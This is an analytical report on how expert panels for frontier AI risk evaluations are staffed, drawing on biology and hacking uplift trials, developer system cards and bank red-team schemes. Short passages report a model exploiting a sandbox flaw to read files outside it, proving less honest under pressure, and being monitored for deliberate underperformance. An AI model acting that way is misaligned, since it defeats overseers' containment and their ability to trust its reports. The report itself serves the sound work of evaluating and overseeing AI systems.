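That afternoon, the staff member runs the 9 cases again, once with the original description and once with the photograph. The repeat with the description matters because the institute picked these cases for having failed, and some would probably succeed on a second try by luck. The grader marks all 18 answers without knowing which came from descriptions and which from photographs. The model gets 2 right from the descriptions and 7 from the photographs. The main problem was elicitation, and the institute can fix it by telling testers to upload the photographs.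 The institute also asks the developer for a version of the model that will answer the 2 refused questions.

The 3 remaining failures could be errors by the model or by the grader. The institute pays for an hour with a technician who grows cells every day. For each case, she sees the model's diagnosis and the one in the answer key, without being told which is which, and she prefers the model's in 2 of the 3. Three cases are too few to estimate how often the key is wrong, but they are enough to show that the grader cannot rely on it.

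The institute recruits the technician as a second grader for the main assessment and has her check the rest of the key. It doesn't hire the virologist, because nothing in the logs depended on knowledge of viruses. If the photographs had made no difference, it would have asked an experienced model user to try the 9 cases before deciding that the model couldn't solve them.

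## Do specialists reach different answers from generalists?

The institute in the invented case recruited a technician because she saw things that its original grader had missed. Any late addition to a panel depends on the expectation that the new expert will do the same. If a better-matched expert would reach the same answer as the existing panel, the assessment gains nothing from the delay and expense of finding one.

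A close match between an expert's specialty and the task matters a great deal for some jobs and very little for others. The evidence comes from comparisons of virologists with skilled forecasters, plant-disease specialists with other biologists, and technical people with novices.

### Predicting what novices could do

The trial that Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site from June to August 2025 gave experts a rare chance to make testable predictions. The 153 novices worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with no protocols to follow. Half had that summer's leading AI models, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

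Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead, so the trial doesn't show which group was better. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, participants with models did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and producing the virus (18% against 12%), and slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

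Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the survey. It included 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, along with 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their median predictions for the share of novices completing all three tasks were as follows:

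| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Virology and biosecurity experts combined | 20% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, with errors of less than 2 points for the internet group and about 11 for the group with models. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were off by about 23 and 35 points. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

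But the virologists' two medians are only 10 points apart, and the superforecasters' are 8 points apart, which suggests that the virologists' extra error came mainly from overrating what novices could do in a laboratory, with or without AI. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how many ways a beginner can get it wrong. If that explains the error, someone who teaches beginners might have predicted better than a leading researcher, but the survey didn't include such a group.

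With so few people in each group, these comparisons are noisy. The clearest difference, between the virologists and everyone else on the group with models, fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). However, the order of the three groups held in more than three quarters of the random resamples Parry and colleagues drew from the data. They also ranked everyone on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 consisted of 10 superforecasters, 5 biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to profession, the chance of finding no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. That figure makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because the calculation was made after seeing the result.

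Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and each other's predictions. Most lowered their forecasts of how well novices with models would do in future trials. The median forecast was now 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They also re-estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. On that question, 26 people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Parry and colleagues do not break these revisions down by profession, so it is unclear whether the virologists, who had the most to correct, changed their minds more than the others.

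On the outbreak question, individuals differed far more than groups did. The middle half of the first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference, while the median for the most accurate forecasters was below the median for everyone by less than a factor of two. Two small panels drawn from the same 77 people could easily give estimates ten times apart. If an organiser asks one more specialist for a probability and gets a different answer, the difference probably reflects the choice of specialist more than it does the risk.

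The trial's planners made the same kind of mistake as the virologists. They chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete all three tasks. For the internet group, their estimate for growing cells was nearly right (53% expected, 55% actual), but they expected 58.5% to assemble the DNA and only 18% did. Hong and colleagues write that the work was much harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. A larger pilot with real novices might have helped, but more consultation with the same kind of expert probably would not have.

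### Looking again at the notebooks

A later reanalysis of the trial changed an important conclusion. According to the original count, 56 of the participants with access to models requested the right materials for the DNA assembly task but only 12 finished it, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio checked what the participants had actually used.

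Many participants requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 participants used the wrong pieces, and another 4 used the right pieces with the wrong method. The models often made wrong suggestions, which probably contributed to these mistakes. Only 29 participants had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count.

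Why novices struggled matters for how the trial is used, because better models would not help them much if the obstacle was poor manual skill, but might if bad advice was a large part of it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

Hong and colleagues had set the task, so they already knew which pieces were right. The reanalysis differed mainly in using notebooks, which showed what participants did, instead of requests for materials. Its different result therefore doesn't show that the trial needed better biologists. An organiser with a puzzling result should show the existing experts more of the records before looking for new experts.

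### Specialists and generalists with the same model

Anthropic came closer to a direct test of specialist knowledge when it assessed Mythos 5.1. In an exercise run with Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in language models. The pairs had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The same independent experts graded all five pairs.

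The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

The specialists noticed a tradeoff that the model had not flagged. It arose because their plans combined several resistance genes, some of which act on connected pathways. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group conclude that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, while the specialists kept a modest advantage in spotting technical details and suggesting alternatives.

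The exercise was too small to establish that specialists and generalists are equally good. Even if expertise made no difference, the two specialist teams would have had a 10% chance of outscoring all three generalist teams, because the two kinds of team can be ranked in ten equally likely ways. The overall scores may also hide a fatal flaw, because a plan with one could still get nearly full marks if graders add up marks for its many parts. Anthropic describes the problems the specialists caught as minor, but it did not test any of the plans in a field.

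The specialists contributed an observation that someone could make in a few minutes while reading a plan. An organiser might get most of the benefit by having generalists do the 16 hours of work and paying a specialist to review the result. None of the generalist teams had such a review, so the exercise didn't test whether it would be enough.

Anthropic also used its STEM Fellows as red teamers for the first time. They tried to design a new or enhanced biological agent, following instructions similar to those given to the outside experts. The model helped them choose a target and refine an approach. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with large gaps in the laboratory protocols and the practical side of the operation, whereas the outside experts' scenarios were largely feasible.

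Specialists seem to have had a clearer advantage here than in the crop exercise, possibly because the fellows' training was further from the subject than a microbiologist's is from plant disease. But the outside experts rated the feasibility of their own scenarios, which may have exaggerated the difference. Experts and generalists both reported that the model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design however they worded the request, so either group could have identified this limitation.

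Specialist knowledge does not always help people get more out of an AI system. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents (models that can take actions such as running software) could operate specialised biology programs. They imitated users with different levels of knowledge by varying the amount of biological detail in the prompts. The extra detail helped on some tasks but not reliably, and many models appeared to do worse on one task. The agents often failed because they mishandled data or got stuck while working on their own. The added biological detail did not address those problems, which a software engineer would have been more likely to fix than a biologist.

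### Who gains most from help with hacking?

Study subjects differ from the other experts on a panel because the organisers measure their ability instead of relying on it. A trial for the UK AI Security Institute shows how the choice of subjects can change an estimate of uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) describes how RAND set 157 people a series of hacking challenges, in which half the participants had AI models.

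On the easiest of three simulated attacks, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people enough basic skill and motivation to keep going.

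A study that recruited only technical people might therefore have reported less than a third of the uplift that novices got. But the estimates were generally not statistically significant, and other data suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. The organiser, the training company Hack The Box, did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams with AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. The contest also tested agents, while RAND's participants used chatbots.

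Newer agents soon made both comparisons outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers did little more than restart frozen processes. For these challenges, the difference between a novice and a technical user had largely disappeared.

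Recruiting more novices in response to the May results would have refined a test that was already too easy. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need people to defend the systems under attack, and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill. Nobody could have seen this need from the first trial, because its harder attacks seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement.

### Could an AI model replace the missing expert?

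When a panel lacks a specialist, an organiser could ask a model instead of searching for a person, and the case for doing so has become much stronger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and SecureBio, reported in February 2026 that novices using AI models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The ten novices who answered the written questions had backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. With models, they scored 0.413 on questions about handling human pathogens, compared with 0.310 for the experts. On virology, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The experts scored higher only on molecular biology, with 0.325 against 0.253.

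The conditions favoured the novices. They had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 and could not use models. An organiser choosing between a specialist and a generalist would normally let both use AI, and this study doesn't show which would do better in that case.

Answering benchmark questions is also easier than replacing an expert on a panel. Benchmark questions have an answer key, so researchers can check who was right. An assessment of a new capability often has no key, so the organiser needs someone who can tell a correct answer from one that only sounds plausible. The novices with models were poor at this, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident.

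Automated testers could do some of the probing. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained to attack other models. On a set of test scenarios, it succeeded substantially more often than human red teamers. The paper adds that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that the automated tester does not consider. An organiser who already knows what to test could reasonably use such a tool in place of more testers, but one who suspects that the panel has overlooked a whole subject has more reason to recruit a person.

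The main objection is that the system under test would be helping to judge itself. For Mythos 5.1, this would have been circular. One of Anthropic's questions was whether the model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity limits the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Using the model in place of a specialist to answer that question would have assumed that it could. Anthropic decided that it could not, partly because the model makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

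Those mistakes are a more immediate problem than any attempt by the model to deceive its assessors. In the crop exercise, the model failed to mention the tradeoff between resistance genes. If it had also graded the plans, it might well have missed the tradeoff again, and the score would have looked like independent confirmation. Deception is harder to rule out. Anthropic's monitoring found no cases of the model deliberately underperforming, but its tests found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

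Using another company's model as the judge would reduce both problems. It would be less likely to protect the system under test, and it would make some different mistakes. The two models might still share some mistakes, since developers train their models on much of the same public text. Comparing the AI judge's judgments with people's is a better safeguard. Lee and colleagues, who used a jury of language models to grade the agents' work, also tested the jury's accuracy and consistency. Such a check requires some answers known to be right, and a panel missing a specialist may have nobody who can supply them.

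This leaves AI a useful but limited role. A model can read a thousand transcripts and list possible errors, or suggest which kinds of expert the panel lacks. A specialist loses an hour checking a false alarm, but if the organiser relies on the model to conclude that nothing is missing, a real danger could go unexamined. It therefore makes sense to use a model to find reasons for recruiting more experts, but not to rely on it when deciding that no more are needed.

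### Which jobs need a close match?

The case for matching experts closely to the subject is strongest when they grade written plans and advice, as Amazon's two pools of graders showed for chemical weapons. Specialists also tend to notice flaws that are easy to miss in a fluent answer. The need for a close match is much smaller when instruments can take the measurements. Active Site's staff used machines to count cells, sequence DNA and measure virus, so a second virologist would hardly have changed the scores.

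Task writers need enough subject knowledge to set a correct problem, but that doesn't make them good judges of its difficulty. The organisers of the Active Site trial expected too many novices to succeed, and on the second day they had to relax a requirement because so few participants were meeting it. Later, before learning who had used a model, they cut the threshold for producing virus to a fifth of its original level because they realised they had given participants too little DNA. Trial runs are a better way to fix such problems than asking another expert.

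A broadly trained scientist working with someone skilled at using models may be able to do most of the probing, as the microbiologists did in the crop exercise. A specialist is worth adding to answer questions from the logs that those two cannot, or to review their best results. The STEM Fellows' weaker plans suggest that the generalist's background cannot be too far from the subject.

Study subjects need to match the threat model: if the worry is about amateur hackers, professional ones will give the wrong estimate.

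Judging the overall risk takes at least two kinds of knowledge. A virologist can explain what steps a novice would still have to complete after producing a harmless virus in a laboratory. The forecasting survey gives some reason to ask a skilled forecaster, instead of the virologist, how likely the novice is to complete them.

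## How are expert panels for frontier models staffed today?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers staff expert panels with employees, outside experts hired individually, and teams from specialist firms. Anthropic releases models so often that its reports show how its staffing changed over eighteen months.

### Anthropic, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

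The table shows whom Anthropic used to test four of its models for chemical and biological risks.

| Model | Released | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Study participants contracted through outside firms; Deloitte, a consultancy, as grader |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | An expert red team, perhaps of 12 or more; participants in two biology uplift trials |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Experts in biology and chemistry, including three chemists; Anthropic's STEM Fellows; five biologists paired with language model experts; 57 people who set a human score on a design task |
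| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 16 participants in each of two research exercises |

The figure for the size of the Mythos Preview red team is less reliable than the others because it comes from *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card. Anthropic also ran two uplift trials for that model, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's reported results from human testers come from red teaming and the crop-protection exercise.

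The panel's question also became harder. Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic already treats its leading models as past the first threshold and applies the matching safeguards, so experts' opinions now matter mainly for the second.

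Automated tests had mostly settled whether the model met the first threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. For the second threshold, Anthropic used two automated tests of biological design, but people working with the model noticed most of the weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgement, that persuaded Anthropic the model fell short.

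In June 2026, before it assembled the Mythos 5.1 panel, Anthropic described its decision that Mythos 5 had not crossed the second threshold as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The Mythos 5.1 panel included new people, the STEM Fellows, but they are employees, not the world-leading specialists whom the threshold concerns. Recruiting more of those specialists would have been a natural response to the uncertainty, because their opinions settle the matter.

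The largest group in the Mythos 5.1 tests was 57 people who designed RNA sequences for a computer to score, a task that required no judgement about danger. Anthropic worked on the task with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The participants came from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and Anthropic could compare their scores with the model's. The three chemists had to decide for themselves how useful the model was. Anthropic therefore had far fewer people where it relied on opinion than where a computer could do the scoring.

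Anthropic also brought some experts back. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equally helpful or less helpful. A completely new panel could not have made that comparison directly, and a difference between two panels' average scores might only reflect stricter graders. However, returning experts may try the same things again and miss the same problems.

The exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main results from Anthropic's system card. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. A team of phage experts submitted the highest-rated report, though no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In the earlier crop exercise, the graders could not reliably tell specialists from generalists. One winning team is weak evidence that specialists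 have regained an advantage.

Most participants (13 of 16 in the phage scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 8.4 days. These are all guesses, because nobody did the work without a model. Such guesses can be far off, as when virologists overestimated novices in the Active Site trial. The graders could have checked their estimate if a few teams had worked without the model. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days could also reflect harder scenarios or different graders.

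### Did early results change the panels?

Anthropic writes that its methods must evolve as new evidence emerges, and some have. It plans to drop its DNA design test because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the designs would work. This is a clear case of results changing an assessment, but the change is to a test rather than to the choice of experts. Anthropic's description of the STEM Fellows' work does not connect their recruitment to any earlier finding. The biology passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the Mythos 5.2 card don't explain the larger exercise either. The team of jailbreakers that RAND added late is still the clearest example of an early result leading organisers to recruit.

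Anthropic's rules allow it to use fewer people on a model that does not advance the frontier. It may skip uplift trials and other demanding work for such a model, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This saves experts' time for the models that need it most. But Anthropic must then judge how capable a model is before running the trials that would measure some of its capabilities, so it could miss one unusual strength in a model with ordinary benchmark scores.

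Frequent releases give a developer another way to recruit experts in stages. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after that. It could use one panel's findings to choose the next panel, without adding anyone partway through an assessment or correcting late scores. But the first model is already in use by the time the new experts arrive, so if they find a danger the earlier panel missed, the company has to deal with it after release.

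Two findings from these assessments could have guided such a choice. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but it suggests adding an expert in software containment, even to a test about another subject. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, teams reported serious practical problems with the product and its tools, which the model may not have caused. An engineer who fixed those problems during a trial run might have improved the results more than another phage expert would have.

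Recruiting experts in response to an early result also requires some idea of which results should prompt it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the second threshold but asks what score would have crossed it. He also doubts that Anthropic's method will detect a decisive change in advance. Without a stated score, the company has no obvious trigger for recruiting more experts as a model approaches the threshold.

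### Networks, single contracts and specialist firms

Developers can reach experts faster if they have already found and vetted them. In 2023, OpenAI set up the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, a standing group of outside testers, and it calls on members whose expertise suits a particular model. A network like this shortens the search for a second biologist, but it helps less when the first probe reveals a need for expertise that nobody considered when choosing the members.

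OpenAI also keeps using testers' discoveries after the testers have left. For GPT-6 Astra, it combined internal and external attempts to get around the model's safeguards with new rounds of automated attacks, and checked that jailbreaks from earlier test periods no longer worked. These repeat tests free human testers to look for new problems, but they don't cover subjects that earlier testers never tried.

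OpenAI has sometimes acted without waiting for its experts to settle the question. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause serious biological harm. Anthropic treated the first threshold similarly. Once a company has decided to apply the safeguards, another expert opinion on whether they are necessary is less useful, and the expert could test the safeguards instead.

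Other organisations recruit for a single campaign, as Google DeepMind did for STAR and RAND did for its hacking trial for the UK AI Security Institute. Recruiting afresh lets the organisers match people to a threat model, but it takes longer than calling on a network, and they may lose touch with the participants before anyone thinks of a follow-up question. The Institute also runs its own tests, and Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 has a section on them in its chapter on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

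Amazon's work on its Nova models came closest to staged recruitment. A contractor ran expert red teaming first and uplift studies afterwards, so the red team's findings could help it choose the scenarios, participants and graders for the more expensive studies. Amazon's large study of a pre-release model still covered all four CBRN fields. That was probably wise, since a red team might find nothing in radiology only because it had no radiologist.

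A specialist firm can run an entire exercise. Frontier Design Group ran the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names it as one of the outside evaluators for the next release, three weeks later. A public search lasting 20 business days would not fit between those releases, so a developer working at that pace depends on firms and people it already knows. Deloitte has also worked for Anthropic more than once. It graded plans for Opus 4, and it helped SecureBio and Signature Science, a scientific consultancy, write two long virology tasks that Anthropic reused for Mythos 5.1.

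For less specialised work, Anthropic pays workers on data platforms to compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. But it ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is different because METR reaches its own conclusions. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement that covered only AI research and development, meaning how far a model can speed up or automate building better models. It had access to the model for 10 business days. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few of its own tests and called the assessment preliminary. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it.

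METR's work on Mythos 5.2 shows how an outside team can learn more through better access, without adding members. METR (2026) made its observations on 23 September, using the model and some information from Anthropic. It later finished a broader assessment that drew on much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment for its fuller view. According to Mowshowitz, the later assessment estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, outside experts need to see how the company's researchers work, which testing the model alone cannot show.

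Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about 32 working days after METR's observations. If another outside team had noticed a missing specialty on the same day as METR's observations, a 20-day search by the company would have left the new expert about 12 working days before release, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice considers suitable for most evaluations. An expert from a standing network could have started almost at once and had the full 20 days. Because METR tested an early version of the model, a specialist who started then would also have needed to check the final version.

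### Was the Mythos 5.1 panel too small?

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence for Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the second threshold. They agreed with the decision but thought it relied too heavily on the opinions of a few people. By their estimate, fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three of them rated the model's help with chemical weapons.

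The reviewers' estimate of fewer than ten experts can be right only if they meant to count just those who rated weapons scenarios. Nine people in the crop exercise answered a question about the model's usefulness, and the three chemists bring the total to twelve, before counting the biologists on the red team or the graders. The complaint about chemistry is stronger, because adding plant biologists doesn't make up for a missing chemist. The three chemists gave scores of 3, 3 and 0, so a fourth who gave a 0 would have cut the median from 3 to 1.5.

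However, a lower median would have supported Anthropic's decision. The dangerous mistake would be to overlook a model that could replace a world-leading specialist, which is a 4 on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given any of its models a 4. More chemists would reduce the chance that the absence of 4s is luck, since one of them might choose a problem on which the model does unusually well.

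They would do less to fix a problem with the scale itself. A score of 4 means the model offered rare and crucial insights that few experts could provide. An ordinary specialist may not recognise such an insight, and may mark it as an error because it contradicts standard practice. Anthropic describes its panel as experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity, which does not establish whether any was a world-leading specialist in developing new agents. For this threshold, having one such specialist read the best transcripts could be more useful than adding five competent chemists.

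The reviewers also objected that no outside group had assessed the chemical and biological risks, as METR had done for AI research. Frontier Design Group and the independent graders were from outside the company, but they ran and graded one exercise and did not judge the overall risk. The reviewers suggested giving an outside assessor the unpublished data and answers to follow-up questions, as SecureBio had received for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports. The assessor could then check whether the experts' notes support the conclusion without the company having to repeat the tests.

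The reviewers also criticized the elicitation. In the RNA task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and the people's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had received two to ten times the model's resources. If the model would have done better with more resources, Anthropic needs to pay for more computing before it looks for more biologists.

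The reviewers acknowledged that their main request may become impractical as models improve faster, because panels take weeks. They wanted developers to create more automated tests for the second threshold, and noted that Anthropic had introduced none since May. Such tests would reduce the number of people needed for each release, but specialists would still have to write them and check that a high score is meaningful. The DNA test that Anthropic is dropping shows how easily a test can fail that check.

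Anthropic's next two assessments partly addressed the reviewers' requests, though not necessarily because of the review. Frontier Design and METR both tested Opus 5.5 before release, and the Mythos 5.2 exercise had more participants. Neither change is quite what the reviewers asked for. METR's work for Anthropic concerned AI research. The Mythos 5.2 exercise had 16 participants in each scenario, but participants produce work for someone else to judge, so the increase does not mean that more experts judged the danger.

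### What the rules ask about evaluators

Anthropic has a single compliance framework for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). In it, the company describes how it seeks advice from outside experts, and Anthropic says their input contributes to its decisions about releasing models.

The Code requires evaluation teams to have knowledge of the particular risk. It also calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators with significant expertise in that risk and experience testing models. It makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a company that has searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable for a rare specialty, but it means that the fields with the fewest experts are most likely to go without outside evaluation.

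SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could meet that requirement without saying how many chemists took part, what their specialties were or when they joined. The STREAM checklist would not provide these details either, because it does not cover red teaming and uplift studies, which depend most on the choice of people.

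None of these rules explicitly requires a developer to revise its panel after early findings. The Code comes closest, because it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and capabilities. If that testing revealed a risk in a field that nobody on the team knew, the team would no longer meet the Code's expertise requirement, and the company would have to find someone who knew the field. The Code would help less with a gap within a field, because a company that discovered its model was unusually good at one branch of chemistry could keep its existing chemists even if none of them worked in that branch.

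## What do security tests show about bringing in testers in stages?

European banks already do something close to what the AI rules leave out. To test a bank's computer security, one firm studies who might attack the bank and how, and a second firm then uses that research to plan its test attacks. Both schemes described here make the bank hire the testers before the research begins, so the findings affect what the testers do much more than which testers the bank hires.

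### Hiring both firms first

The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes rules for these tests under the name TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming. The tests take place on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. A small control team inside the firm runs the test, and the staff who defend the firm's systems don't know it is happening. A test manager from a public authority checks that everyone follows the rules.

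According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a bank has up to six months from its official notification to decide what to test and to hire a threat intelligence provider and a red team. The provider researches likely attackers and the bank's weak points, and the red team carries out the attacks. The provider must come from outside the bank, and the red team normally does too. The bank must hire both before the testing phase, which starts with the intelligence work.

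British regulators have used a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, an assessment cannot move past the hiring stage until the bank being tested has contracts with both an intelligence firm and a testing firm.

| Stage | TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, including hiring both firms | Up to 6 months | About 6 weeks |
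| Intelligence | 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Test plan | 2 to 3 weeks | Testers write a draft during the intelligence phase |
| Attacks | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including final planning and review |
| Closure | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's review of the reports | About 4 weeks |

The CBEST stages add up to 34 weeks, or just under eight months, but the average project takes 9 to 12 months. The Bank of England says the timing depends partly on how efficiently the bank being tested hires the two firms and when they are available.

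Slow hiring is one reason to sign up the testers early. Another is that they can improve the intelligence work. They know which attacks they could carry out, so they can object to an unworkable scenario before anyone plans around it. The Bank of England finds that the greatest efficiency gains come from early reviews of the draft intelligence and from the handover between the firms. A bank that waited for the intelligence before hiring would lose this advice and have to search for testers mid-project. But a bank that hires early has to choose its testers before it knows which attackers they will imitate.

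Some research can be done before the hiring. The ECB strongly recommends that each country produce a general report on the threats to its financial sector, which every bank can use when deciding what to test. AI developers could share a similar report on what recent models can do, at little cost to each. But such a report would describe past findings, so one based on the uplift studies before Amazon's would have pointed mainly to biology, not to the radiological weapons where Amazon found material uplift.

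### How the intelligence becomes a test plan

In a TIBER-EU test, the intelligence provider looks for bank employees' leaked passwords, software with known weaknesses, web addresses that resemble the bank's, and ways into its buildings. It also studies who the attackers are, what they want and how they usually work. From this research, the provider proposes a broad set of scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. One has to involve an interruption of service, one a change to data and one a leak. The red team advises on whether the scenarios are feasible.

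The red team then plans the attacks in detail. Suppose the provider has found employees' passwords for sale and learned that a criminal group alters payment records at similar banks. The testers might plan to log in with one of those passwords, move from that employee's computer to the payment system and show that they could change a record there. Reaching that record would be the "flag", the goal used to judge whether the attack worked. The bank sets at least one flag for each system before the intelligence phase and can revise the flags afterwards. The control team and the test manager must both approve the finished plan.

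The red team's core members are already in place by this point, so the ECB asks for breadth from the start. *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) requires at least three people: a manager with five years' experience of such testing and two testers with at least two years each. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The guidance lists skills ranging from writing software that exploits flaws to breaking into buildings and tricking employees. Three experienced people could plausibly cover most of these, but no three could cover virology, chemical weapons and reactor engineering at the level an AI assessment needs. A broad core team therefore solves less of the staffing problem for AI assessments.

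The guidance also provides two ways to add people later. The testing firm must have replacements available, including for specific technologies. After talking to the test manager and the head of the control team, the red team can also consult an outsider, such as a programmer or a specialist in a particular system. An outsider who is not directly involved in the test needs only a background check.

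AI assessments could copy this second arrangement fairly easily. If a first probe turned up an odd answer about radioactive materials, a firm already under contract could ask a radiochemist to read that one transcript. The radiochemist would not need to go through the training and checks required of graders.

The ECB is more cautious about changing the core team. It warns that frequent turnover may harm a test, and the test manager and the head of the control team must both agree to any change. CBEST may allow less informal help, because a bank has to alert the regulators if it suspects a firm of using underqualified staff for important work.

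Under TIBER-EU, the same company can supply both the intelligence and the attacks, but only with separate teams. The testers may not unduly influence the intelligence report before the handover, because they could steer the bank towards the attacks they are best at. They can still comment on the report, so that their advice on feasibility isn't lost, but the intelligence provider remains responsible for writing it. An AI assessment risks a similar bias if the experts on its first probe also recommend the next recruits. A biologist may recommend more biologists out of habit, or because their own firm would get the work.

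### Changing the plan during the test

Once the attacks begin, the control team and the test manager must approve any change to the plan, but testers who find one route blocked are supposed to look for another way to the flag. The intelligence provider continues to supply new information during the test. In CBEST, the testers discuss changes to the scenarios with the bank and, where needed, the regulator.

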